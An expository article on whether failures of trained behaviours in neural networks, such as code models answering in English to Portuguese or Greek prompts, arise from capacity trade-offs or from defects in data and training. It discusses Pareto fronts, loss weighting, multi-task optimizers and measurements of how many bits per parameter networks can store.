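# Whether failures of trained behaviours in neural networks can be explained by trade-offs under limited capacity

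## Trade-off or defect: the question and its terms

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually train one network to do many things, and it often does some of them worse than they wanted. There are two broad explanations for such a failure. The network may have been too small to learn everything it was trained to do, so it lost the behaviour that contributed least to its overall performance in training. Or a network of the same size could have learned everything, but there was a fault in the data or the training method. A bigger network fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

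A developer trains a small language model to write code and to reply in the user's language. When a user asks in Portuguese for a function that sorts a list of dates, the code works, but the explanation and comments are often in English. The model may lack the capacity for both good code and reliable Portuguese, and have kept English because it takes less capacity. Or it may have plenty of capacity, and the training failed to teach it to reply in the user's language.

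Real models write code comments in English even when the file or prompt is in another language. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had five code models write comments for files in Dutch, Greek, Polish, Chinese and English. The models wrote almost only English unless the prompt included the first three tokens (words or fragments of words) of the original comment. These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but large models do the same. According to *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), models of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families wrote mostly English comments in Python code when the prompt was in Hindi or Italian.

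### How a network learns

*Parameters* are the numbers a network uses to turn an input into an output. Training changes their values but not their number, so a developer sets the size of the network before training it.

The *training loss* measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, 2025). A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and nine tenths gives 0.11.

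A *gradient update* is one small change to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as a landscape with a height for every setting of the parameters, and training as steps downhill. The steps lead to a low point, but not necessarily the lowest one.

*Pre-training* is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of online text, and gains most of its language and programming skills by doing so.

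*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that the loss is generally the same as in pre-training.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups these methods with fine-tuning as "post-training".

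### Capacity, objectives and the Pareto front

*Capacity* is how much a network of a given size can store or represent. Researchers measure it in bits, in parameters, or in width, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Some use the word more loosely. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a model of fixed size got worse as the number of languages grew past a few, and that extra data did not help. It attributes this to "capacity", but uses the word to cover fewer parameters per language, less training per language, and interference between languages. Only the first is capacity in the strict sense, and the paper's experiment could not separate the three.

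An *objective* is a quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the prediction loss on Python files or a reward for answering in the user's language. To train on several objectives, developers usually multiply each loss by a weight, add the results, and update the network to reduce this *weighted sum*. The weights determine the compromise between the objectives.

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, according to the standard definition in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. If every possible network of three billion parameters were a dot on a chart, with code quality on one axis and the share of replies in the right language on the other, the front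 would be the outer edge of the cloud of dots. Both measures can improve from a dot inside the cloud, but once a network is on the front, improving its language makes its code worse. A larger network of the same design has a front at least as far out, because its extra parameters could in principle do nothing.

Whether a model lies on the Pareto front depends on which objectives are counted. A model that looks needlessly bad at code and Portuguese may be using its capacity for organic chemistry, and it could lie on the front once chemistry is included. Anyone who calls a failure avoidable is therefore making a claim about everything the network was supposed to do, including things nobody measured.

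*Interference* occurs when an update for one task harms a network's performance on another. For example, an update on a batch of Python can shift parameters that the network also uses for replies in Portuguese. This can happen while the network still has unused capacity elsewhere, so interference does not mean that the network is full. The two do tend to occur together, though. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) reports less interference in larger models.

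### Five diagnoses

A *capacity trade-off* is a failure that lies on the Pareto front for a network of a given size and would disappear in a larger one. In the example, the parameters that would make the Portuguese reliable are used for programming, and reassigning them would raise the loss through worse code by more than it lowered the loss through better Portuguese. *ATLAS* (2025) found this kind of competition between languages. It fitted a formula for how the loss on each language depends on model size, data and the number of languages, and found that adding languages imposed a mild penalty when size was limited, which a larger model could offset. A capacity trade-off is therefore a plausible explanation for clumsy Portuguese. It is less plausible for a model that writes good Portuguese on request and English otherwise, since a rule about which language to use ought to take far less capacity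 than the language itself.

Objectives have *conflicting targets* when they require different outputs for the same input. Suppose half the Portuguese requests in the fine-tuning data have Portuguese answers and the other half have English ones, and nothing in the requests indicates which to expect. A model of any size then achieves the lowest loss by giving each language half the probability. Slightly mixed data need not do much harm. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a translated training set with English residue in a few percent of its text. The model trained on it still used the target language 98.4% to 99.9% of the time.

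The remaining diagnoses are all *defects*: failures that a network of the same size could avoid at no cost to its other objectives.

In a *defect of the search*, a better network of the same size exists but the gradient updates never reach it. Howe and Wingate (2026) demonstrated such a defect in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They gave every token in an English vocabulary up to eight interchangeable copies, as if the same language came in eight alphabets, and trained small models on these versions. The models learned each version more or less separately and ended with a higher loss than models trained on a single version. When all copies of a token were given the same starting values, a model of the same size matched the single-version model. A better solution was therefore possible at that size, but training from an ordinary random start had not found it. A coding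 model could likewise store programming knowledge once for English prompts and again for Portuguese ones. It would then run out of capacity, and from outside it would look just like a network that was too small.

A *defect of generalization* means that the network learned the behaviour only for inputs like those in training. For example, the developer may have rewarded Portuguese replies in ordinary conversation but never in response to requests for code. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tested a similar case by rewarding models for reasoning in the prompt's language when all the training prompts were in one language. On prompts in other languages, the models reasoned in the prompt's language only 35.0% of the time and in the training language 51.0% of the time. They had apparently learned to use the training language rather than match the user's. Training with prompts in several languages fixed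 the problem, even for languages not included in the training.

Such repairs can have side effects. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model fine-tuned in only one direction reasoned in a language other than English on all 1,000 items, even when the prompt told it to use English. After retraining on pairs whose reasoning matched the question's language, its reasoning was 98% Greek on Greek questions and 100% English on English ones. But a retrained model missed the requested answer format on about a quarter of the Greek items. Whether the original fault counts as a defect in the strict sense depends on whether somebody could have avoided both it and the format errors.

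*Loss of access* is a failure in which the network still stores the knowledge or skill but no longer uses it. The models that Katzy and colleagues tested seem to fit this description, since a three-token prompt is far too short to teach a model Polish. The prompt corrected the language of the comments but not their poorer content. Native speakers rated about 55% of the Greek comments as at least partly correct, against about 92% of the English ones. Limited capacity could still explain this second failure, as could too little Greek in the training data.

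Fine-tuning can make a model stop replying in the right language even though the network is no smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, before and after its developer fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Across six languages, the share of replies wholly in the right language fell from 98.5% to 6.0%. In the paper's own experiments with another model, Command R, fine-tuning on English data alone left that share at 77.8% across a wider set of languages, while a mixture with 10% multilingual data brought it to 98.3%. An instruction in the prompt can also restore much of the behaviour without retraining. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, after a switch to English prompts, one model gave a correct answer in the problem's original language about 15% of the time, and 72% once the prompt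 named the language. The model therefore had the skill, even if one objects that the English prompt was ambiguous and gave it no reason to answer in another language.

A larger model sometimes fails more often than a smaller one. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put a stray Hindi sentence, which included an instruction to ignore it, before English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers, while a related model with 3 billion parameters did so in 1.2%. This is the opposite of what limited capacity would predict, although the two models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

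### What it means for training to tolerate a failure

Training *tolerates* a failure when the best network with the failure has a lower total training loss than the best network of the same size without it.

Suppose the coding model has room to represent one more pattern, or feature. A feature that keeps replies in Portuguese would lower the loss on Portuguese requests by 0.5. These requests make up 2% of the data, so the total loss would fall by 0.01. A feature for a popular Python library would lower the loss on Python requests by only 0.05, but these make up 40% of the data, so the total loss would fall by 0.02. The model therefore learns the library feature, even though each Portuguese request would have gained ten times as much as each Python one. Huang and colleagues define the *utility* of a feature as the frequency of the task times the strength of the feature within it. For a simple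 linear network with room for N features, they proved that keeping the N features with the highest utility gives the lowest total loss.

Failures from capacity trade-offs and failures from conflicting targets are both tolerated failures in this sense, although only those from capacity trade-offs go away as the network gets larger. A failure caused by a defect of the search is not a tolerated failure, because removing it would lower the loss.

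The word does not imply that the model intends anything. The updates follow the slope of a number, and the arithmetic above does not require the network to represent the choice. The word also does not imply that the developer approves. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the behaviour the AI company Anthropic wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith warn that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

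A failure can be optimal for the training loss and still be a fault to the user, most obviously when the loss or reward leaves out something the user cares about. In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in several languages. They rewarded correct answers in the right format and did not penalise replying in English to a Japanese question. The share of answers that were both correct and in the user's language fell from 6.0% to 3.3% as the model drifted into English. When the reward also required the right language, the share rose to 26.3%.

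### Alone and together

The trade-off explanation requires only that a network cannot do the task together with everything else it is trained to do. This is a much weaker claim than that the network cannot do the task at all. Showing that a small model can learn to answer in Portuguese, if it learns nothing else, therefore does not refute the trade-off explanation.

Howe and Wingate illustrate the difference with a model of 35 million parameters that learned one task well alone but poorly alongside another. They trained it on facts about 15,000 invented people. When the facts were written only as biographies, it recalled 83.8% of them. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%, while the model answered nearly all the questions correctly.

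However, success on each task separately and failure when they are combined do not establish a trade-off. The two formats held identical facts, so a network that stored each fact once and used it for both should have lost much less. Giving each format its own set of tokens, which also adds some parameters, brought recall back up to 51.5%. At least part of the drop seems to have come from interference between the formats. A trade-off requires that no network of the same size can do better on one task without doing worse on another, which is much harder to show than a drop in a score.

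In the language example, training overcame an apparent trade-off between accuracy and answering in the user's language. Fan and colleagues also worked with a 3-billion-parameter model that mostly ignored the language of the question. Prompting it to use the user's language worked but lowered its accuracy, which looks like the effect of a capacity limit. They then trained it with partial solutions in each language as hints, which they gradually withdrew. After this training, 17.7% of its answers were both correct and in the right language, whereas before it only 15.7% had been correct in any language. The original model had therefore been well inside the front, at least on those two measures.

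## How several objectives are combined in one training run

A gradient update can lower only one number, which is why training on several objectives usually works on their weighted sum. For two objectives it is

L = w1·L1 + w2·L2

where L1 might be the loss on code and L2 the loss on Portuguese. The weights w1 and w2 are positive numbers that add up to 1.

### How the weights select a point on the front

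The network with the lowest possible L always lies on the Pareto front. If another network of the same size were better at code and no worse at Portuguese, its weighted sum would be lower, so the first network's L would not be the lowest. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives this guarantee for the true minimum, which a real training run may not reach.

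The weights determine which point on the front has the lowest L. Suppose a network divides its capacity between the two tasks, and the loss on each task is 1 divided by the share of capacity it gets. With equal weights, L is lowest at an even split, where both losses are 2. With weights of 0.9 for code and 0.1 for Portuguese, L is lowest when code gets three quarters of the capacity. The loss on code is then 1.33 and the loss on Portuguese is 4, double its value under equal weights, even though the network is the same size.

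On a chart with one loss on each axis, all points with the same L lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising L means sliding this line as far towards the origin as possible while it still touches an achievable result. Changing the weights tilts the line and moves the point where it touches the front.

Developers of language models often set the weights implicitly, through the mixing ratio. If 90% of the training examples are code and 10% are Portuguese, the average loss per example is 0.9·L1 + 0.1·L2, where L1 is the average loss on code and L2 the average loss on Portuguese. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) note in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that changing the data shares is mathematically equivalent to changing the weights, although changing the shares often works better in practice.

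A task with 10% of the data can have far more or far less than 10% of the influence on the model's updates, because some tasks produce much larger gradients than others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on several tasks with reinforcement learning and found that the tasks with larger gradients dominated the updates. The models did not learn correspondingly more on those tasks, and sometimes learned much less.

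### Conflicting targets: a loss that no network can remove

Suppose the same input has answer A in 20% of the training examples and answer B in the other 80%. The network gives A the probability q and B the probability 1 − q. In bits, which means with logarithms to base 2, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.2·log2(q) − 0.8·log2(1 − q)

The slope of this function is zero where 0.2/q = 0.8/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.2. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data, and its loss is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. Any other probability gives a higher loss. For example, the loss is 1 bit if the predictor gives A a probability of 0.5, and 0.79 bits if it gives A a probability of 0.1.

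The minimum of 0.72 bits is the *entropy* of the answers. It does not depend on the size of the network, so a larger network can get closer to it but cannot go below it. Better data can lower the minimum, even to zero if each input contains a cue that shows which answer applies.

Other losses divide in a similar way. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) splits the squared error of a linear network into a part that extra width can remove and a part that remains at any width. *Bayes risk* is the general name for the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, and *excess risk* is a model's loss above that. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) argues for combining the tasks' excess risks instead of their raw losses. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, subtracting each task's Bayes risk does not change which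 network is best, but it does change how the results should be read, since a loss of 0.75 bits is nearly perfect on the task above and might be poor on a task with a Bayes risk of zero.

Conflicting targets also have a Pareto front. If some examples give answer A to an input and others give answer B to the same input, a higher probability for A lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. Changing the mixing ratio moves the network along this front, but a larger network does not improve the front itself. If B is more common and the developer always takes the most probable answer, A never appears in the output, even though the network has learned exactly how common it is.

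A request for Python code and a greeting in Portuguese are different inputs, so a large enough lookup table could list a perfect output for each. Objectives that apply to different inputs conflict only because the same parameters have to produce both outputs, and more capacity can resolve the conflict.

### When the shared layer is too narrow

Hu and colleagues analysed conflicts over shared parameters in a very simple network. Every task predicts a number from the same inputs. A shared layer turns each input into a few intermediate numbers, and each task takes a weighted sum of these using its own weights. The network's width is the number of intermediate numbers.

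If the width is at least the number of tasks, the shared layer can compute the best prediction for each task. Every task then reaches the lowest loss it could reach if trained alone, and the front shrinks to a single point that is optimal for any positive task weights. Hu and colleagues show that a wide enough nonlinear network can also fit every task perfectly. Their construction has one hidden unit for each training example of each task, so it essentially memorises the training set and may not perform well on new data.

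In a narrower network, the tasks have to share the intermediate numbers, and a weighted sum may be unable to select some of the best compromises. Suppose training could produce only these three networks:

| Network | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All three are on the Pareto front, and a developer who needs both tasks to work tolerably well would choose Z. But the weighted sum for Z is 0.55 whatever the weights, while at least one of X and Y always has a sum of 0.50 or less, so no weights select Z. As w1 rises past one half, the lowest sum switches directly from Y to X.

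On the chart, Z sits in a dent in the front, where the sliding line cannot touch it. When the front is *convex*, meaning that it has no dents, each point can be reached with some choice of weights. *SURF* (2026) shows that this also holds for certain problems that look non-convex in the network's parameters but become convex after a change of variables. Other ways of combining losses can reach points in dents. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) points to Chebyshev scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With equal weights, it would select Z.

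Hu and colleagues proved that linear networks generally have some optimal trade-offs that training on a weighted average of the tasks can't reach, when the width is 1 or one less than the number of tasks. Suppose there are three tasks, and the ideal predictions for any two have a correlation of −0.1. A network of width 1 can capture 35% of the explainable variation in every task, and no other solution at that width is better on all three. It can also capture 73% in one task and 18% in each of the others. If the 73% is in the task with the largest weight, the weighted average is at least 36.7%, which is higher than the balanced solution's 35%, so no choice of weights makes the balanced solution the best.

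At width 1, weighted sums can reach the whole front only if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. For tasks drawn at random, the probability that this is possible shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows. The result has not been proved for the widths in between, though Hu and colleagues expect it to hold there.

They also tested the theorem on data from a robot arm. They trained a network of width 1 to predict three of the arm's torques, using 100,000 random weightings of the three objectives. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two torques well and the rest poorly. Two specialized algorithms, which do not minimise a fixed weighted sum, found balanced solutions that none of the 100,000 weightings had produced.

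One remedy is to answer each request with either X or Y, chosen at random with equal probability. The average loss on each task is then 0.50, which is lower than Z's. However, the developer has to store two networks, and each user gets a good or bad answer by chance.

A task can therefore suffer because of how the developer combined the objectives, even in a network that is too small for all of them. Capacity determines which results are possible, while the loss weights and the method of combining the losses determine which of these results training favours. Network X's failure on task 2 is still a capacity trade-off rather than a defect, because moving from X to Z makes task 1 worse. But limited capacity did not require a failure this severe, because the developer could have chosen a milder one without adding parameters.

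### The dispute over specialized optimizers

An *optimizer* is the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Researchers have proposed many specialized optimizers for training on several tasks. Most compute a separate gradient for each task and adjust the gradients before combining them. When two gradients conflict, meaning that they point more than 90 degrees apart, PCGrad (also known as gradient surgery) removes from each the part that opposes the other. MGDA searches for a direction that lowers every loss at once and stops when there is none.

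In 2022, two groups found that specialized methods for combining objectives had little or no advantage over a weighted sum. Xin and colleagues trained small models to translate from English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates, which set the size of each update, at every share. They used the resulting 54 models to find the best trade-offs between the two languages. They then trained models of the same size for the same number of steps with five specialized methods. None of these models beat those trade-offs, so a suitable mixing ratio would have done just as well.

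Making the network two to four times deeper improved the fronts for both languages. The largest model still trained slightly faster than the smallest did with MGDA, which is slow because it computes separate gradients. A developer with computing power to spare would therefore have gained more from extra layers than from a specialized optimizer.

Xin and colleagues also found a trade-off that appeared in training but not on new text. They replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had about 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The training losses still formed a clear trade-off front, but on new text, one mixing ratio of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The specialized methods ended up near equal weights and did much worse.

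Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses without tuning their weights and used standard regularization (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). They tested this on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes, and up to 50 robot manipulation tasks. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours to train, while three of the specialized methods took more than a week.

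Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier papers reported large gains from specialized optimizers because these partly act as regularizers, which gives them an advantage over a plain sum of the losses without regularization. Xin and colleagues attribute the gains to poorly tuned baselines. On the face-attribute task, changing the learning rate affected the results far more than changing the optimizer did, and published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%.

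These experiments do not contradict the theorem. On the face attributes, Kurin and colleagues found that a plain sum without regularization brought the training loss on every task close to its minimum. The network apparently had enough capacity for all 40 tasks, so the theory predicts no difficulty for weighted sums. The translation models are harder to reconcile with the theorem because they did have a front. But the theorem shows only that weighted sums can miss good compromises, not that a given optimizer will find them. It also assumes a linear network in which all tasks share the same inputs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet explain why weighted sums work so well in modern networks.

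### Model size and gradient conflicts

Royer and colleagues studied the effect of network size more directly. They trained image networks of different widths and depths on pairs of tasks or datasets, and compared each with a network of the same size trained on a single dataset. Joint training generally did better relative to separate training as the networks grew. For photographs paired with sketches, it was worse than separate training in small networks and better in large ones.

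The share of conflicting gradients hardly changed with network size. On a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings, changing the learning rate produced more than five times as much variance in this share as changing the network's width. On a set of indoor vision tasks, it produced about 27 times as much. Conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling. Gradient conflict is therefore a poor sign that a network has run out of capacity. Two losses can slope in opposite directions at the current parameters even if other parameter values would serve both tasks well.

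Language models may behave differently, given the lower interference that Huang and colleagues found in larger ones.

In experiments by Royer and colleagues, good weights for the objectives mostly carried over from small networks to large ones, so a developer can save compute by searching for them on a small network. On six image domains, the weights they found raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 48.0% in a narrow network, while PCGrad reached 42.8%. In a network four times as wide, the same kind of search raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. This fits the idea that weights matter less when capacity is plentiful, although it is a single comparison.

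Reweighting the objectives does not always help a small network. In *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) trained 108 image networks, ranging from 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters, on pairs of datasets. Two methods that adjust the objectives' weights during training improved the results only at the largest size.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

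Later studies confirm that weights can make a large difference. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained one network on street scenes to label each pixel, separate individual objects, and estimate disparity, which indicates distance. They compared equal weights with the best of 20 other settings.

| Training | Pixel labelling score (higher is better) | Object separation error | Disparity error |
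| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate network for each task | 66.7 | 10.55 | 0.330 |
| One network, equal weights | 54.2 | 9.96 | 0.392 |
| One network, best weights found | 66.3 | 10.36 | 0.320 |

When the objectives had equal weights, the network looked too small to label pixels well. But a network of the same size with better weights on the objectives labelled them almost as well as one trained only for that task, and its disparity estimates improved too. It separated objects slightly less well than with equal weights, but still better than a network trained only to separate objects. Choosing the best of 20 results slightly overstates the benefit, but a gain of 12 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

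Good weights can be found in fewer than 20 training runs. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, good weights tended to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) uses this pattern to set the weights automatically. The resulting weights were similar to those found by an extensive search, and performance was about as good.

*Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for specialized optimizers. On street scenes, a network trained with an equally weighted sum of the task losses did 22.6% worse on average than separate networks for each task, while one trained with FairGrad, a recent method, did 5.2% worse. But equal weights are a weak baseline for this benchmark. Xin and colleagues had found that the loss for labelling pixels was about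 ten times the loss for estimating depth, and that most of the best models gave labelling a weight below 0.2. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether FairGrad beats a sum with tuned weights.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why removing gradient conflicts may help less than intended. Most optimizers use *momentum*, so each update is largely an average of past gradients. This average can bring conflict back even if a method removes all of it from the current gradient. They found that Muon, a newer general-purpose optimizer, balances the tasks to some extent by itself, because it evens out the strength of the different directions in an update. One specialized method performed 12.4% worse than separate networks when used with the common optimizer Adam, but 2.4% better than them with Muon.

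Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested the theory behind gradient surgery directly in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (September 2026). They trained small networks both to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. Their 63 runs covered every combination of seven training methods, three mixing ratios and three random starts. Conflict between the gradients during training did not reliably predict a network's final performance on the two tasks. Suppressing the conflict completely changed average accuracy by 0.002, far less than the difference between random starts. A plain sum scored 0.814 and a version of PCGrad scored 0.820. Networks trained with MGDA, which is designed to balance tasks, drew the grids perfectly but answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

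These networks had at most 6.7 million parameters, and most of them drew the grids almost perfectly, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where neither task has enough capacity. Gradient surgery has had some success in language models. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), applying it separately to each part of the model worked better than mixing the data, while applying it to the whole model at once was sometimes worse than mixing.

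When a network learns one task poorly, present evidence suggests that changing the weights on the task losses is usually a better first step than using a specialized optimizer, because it takes less compute and often works as well. If the new weights restore the task with little damage to the others, the network's small size did not make the original failure unavoidable.

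## How much a network can store and how mixed data fill it

Showing that a network was too small requires knowing how much it could store and how much there was to learn. Researchers can measure both in bits when the training data consist of facts.

A choice among n equally likely options carries log2(n) bits. For example, if a person is equally likely to have attended any of 300 universities, the right answer carries 8.2 bits. A network that has stored nothing about the person gives each university a probability of 1/300, so its loss on the answer is 8.2 bits. If training raises the probability of the right university to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit, so the network has stored 7.2 bits. Adding up these reductions in loss over all the facts gives the amount of knowledge in the network. The method works best with facts that researchers generate at random, because nothing else the network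 has stored helps to predict them.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun, which together carry 47.6 bits. They wrote the biographies from varied sentence templates and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When each fact had appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

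The models could also use most of this knowledge. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, although models close to their limit lost some accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Random text gives a higher figure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with up to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 options. Each sequence carries 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

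Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to memorise a random label for each short input.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-text method to *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the original network stays fixed. On a network with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Training all of the network's own parameters instead gave 3.95 bits per parameter.

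### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from what is counted. In random text, every token counts towards the total, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts, even though their models also had to learn the wording of the sentences. Their figure was slightly lower when a language model had written the biographies, with more varied wording and some irrelevant details.

Training time matters too, because a network memorises more and more slowly as it fills up. Song and Ye fitted a curve to the number of passes through the data their networks needed, which gives about 15 passes for data that take up 2% of the capacity and about 3,600 for data that take up 51%. Measurements therefore tend to stop before the network is full. Tan and colleagues got readings 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 updates than after 256,000. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound,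 since training may not find the best parameters.

How much each parameter stores also depends on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters in different parts of the same network. An adapter on the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, stored 2.03 bits per parameter, compared with 3.06 for one on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

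A low figure does not always mean that the parameters are full. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a fixed network with random parameters and measured only 0.71 bits stored per parameter. The network's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Training one extra number that multiplied all the outputs raised the figure to 3.23 bits. The adapter had this capacity from the start, but the fixed network prevented the predictions from reflecting it. Song and Ye report a lower figure than Morris and colleagues, but their networks also differ in task, design and training, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

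In these experiments, numerical precision had little effect on capacity down to 8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits had almost no effect on the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits removed more than half of it.

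### How many facts fit in 70 million parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies takes 47.6 bits. The model also has to store which names exist, out of 160 million possible ones. With N people, this takes about log2(160 million/N) bits per person, so N has to satisfy

N × (47.6 + log2(160 million/N)) = 140 million

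The solution is about 2.6 million people, at 53.5 bits each. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure for facts that appear only 100 times, the solution is 1.3 million. The lowest and highest estimates for whole networks, 0.785 and 3.6 bits per parameter, give 1.0 million and 4.8 million.

These numbers assume that the network stores nothing else and stores each fact only once, although Howe and Wingate found that networks sometimes keep redundant copies. The estimate is still useful for comparison. If a 70-million-parameter model fails to learn 100,000 such biographies, the biographies alone cannot have filled it.

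### Junk data

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when most of the training data is useless. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies the models were supposed to learn. The rest came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared.

When each useful biography appeared 100 times, the models trained with junk stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models that saw the same biographies 100 times without junk. Longer training recovered much of the loss. Compared with those same junk-free models, the models trained with junk stored 3 times less after 300 appearances, 1.5 times less after 600 and 1.3 times less after 1,000. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did not reduce the amount of useful knowledge stored.

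Marking the source of the documents helped even more. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia page. With this token, the shortfall after 100 appearances dropped from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and after 300 appearances it disappeared.

The junk seems to have slowed the learning of useful facts, rather than taking up the capacity needed to store them. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk, and the marker restored much of the useful knowledge without adding capacity. Learning was slower possibly because useful and junk biographies looked alike, so without the marker they could be told apart only by name.

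Most of the loss was therefore a defect, since a network of the same size could have stored far more of the useful facts while giving up little else. The experiment does not rule out a smaller, lasting loss, because even after each useful fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the models trained with junk stored less than 1 bit per parameter, compared with about 2 bits for models trained without it.

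### The knapsack model

Unlike this junk, web text contains patterns worth storing. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out how a network should divide its capacity between web text and facts to minimise loss.

Suppose a network can store M bits and training finds the best use for them. A share r of the training data is biographies, and the rest is web text. Within the biographies, each fact comes up with probability p. Storing one more bit of a fact then lowers the total loss by r·p, however many facts the network has already stored, because all the facts are equally common and none helps to predict another.

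For web text, the value of another bit falls as the network learns more. The first bits capture common words and basic grammar, and later bits capture rarer and rarer patterns. Gu and colleagues assume that with m bits devoted to web text, the loss on it is

C + A·m^(−α)

where C is the part of the loss that no network can remove, and A and α are positive constants. One more bit then lowers the total loss by

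(1 − r)·A·α·m^(−α−1)

which shrinks as m grows.

The best solution is the same as for a knapsack with a weight limit and goods that one can divide, such as rice and flour: pack whatever has the highest value per kilogram first. While the next bit of web text is worth more than r·p, all the capacity should go to web text. The two values are equal when m reaches

m* = (A·α·(1 − r)/(r·p))^(1/(α+1))

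The best network with a capacity below m* stores no biographies. Above m*, every additional bit goes to biographies until the network has stored all of them, and further capacity then goes to web text again.

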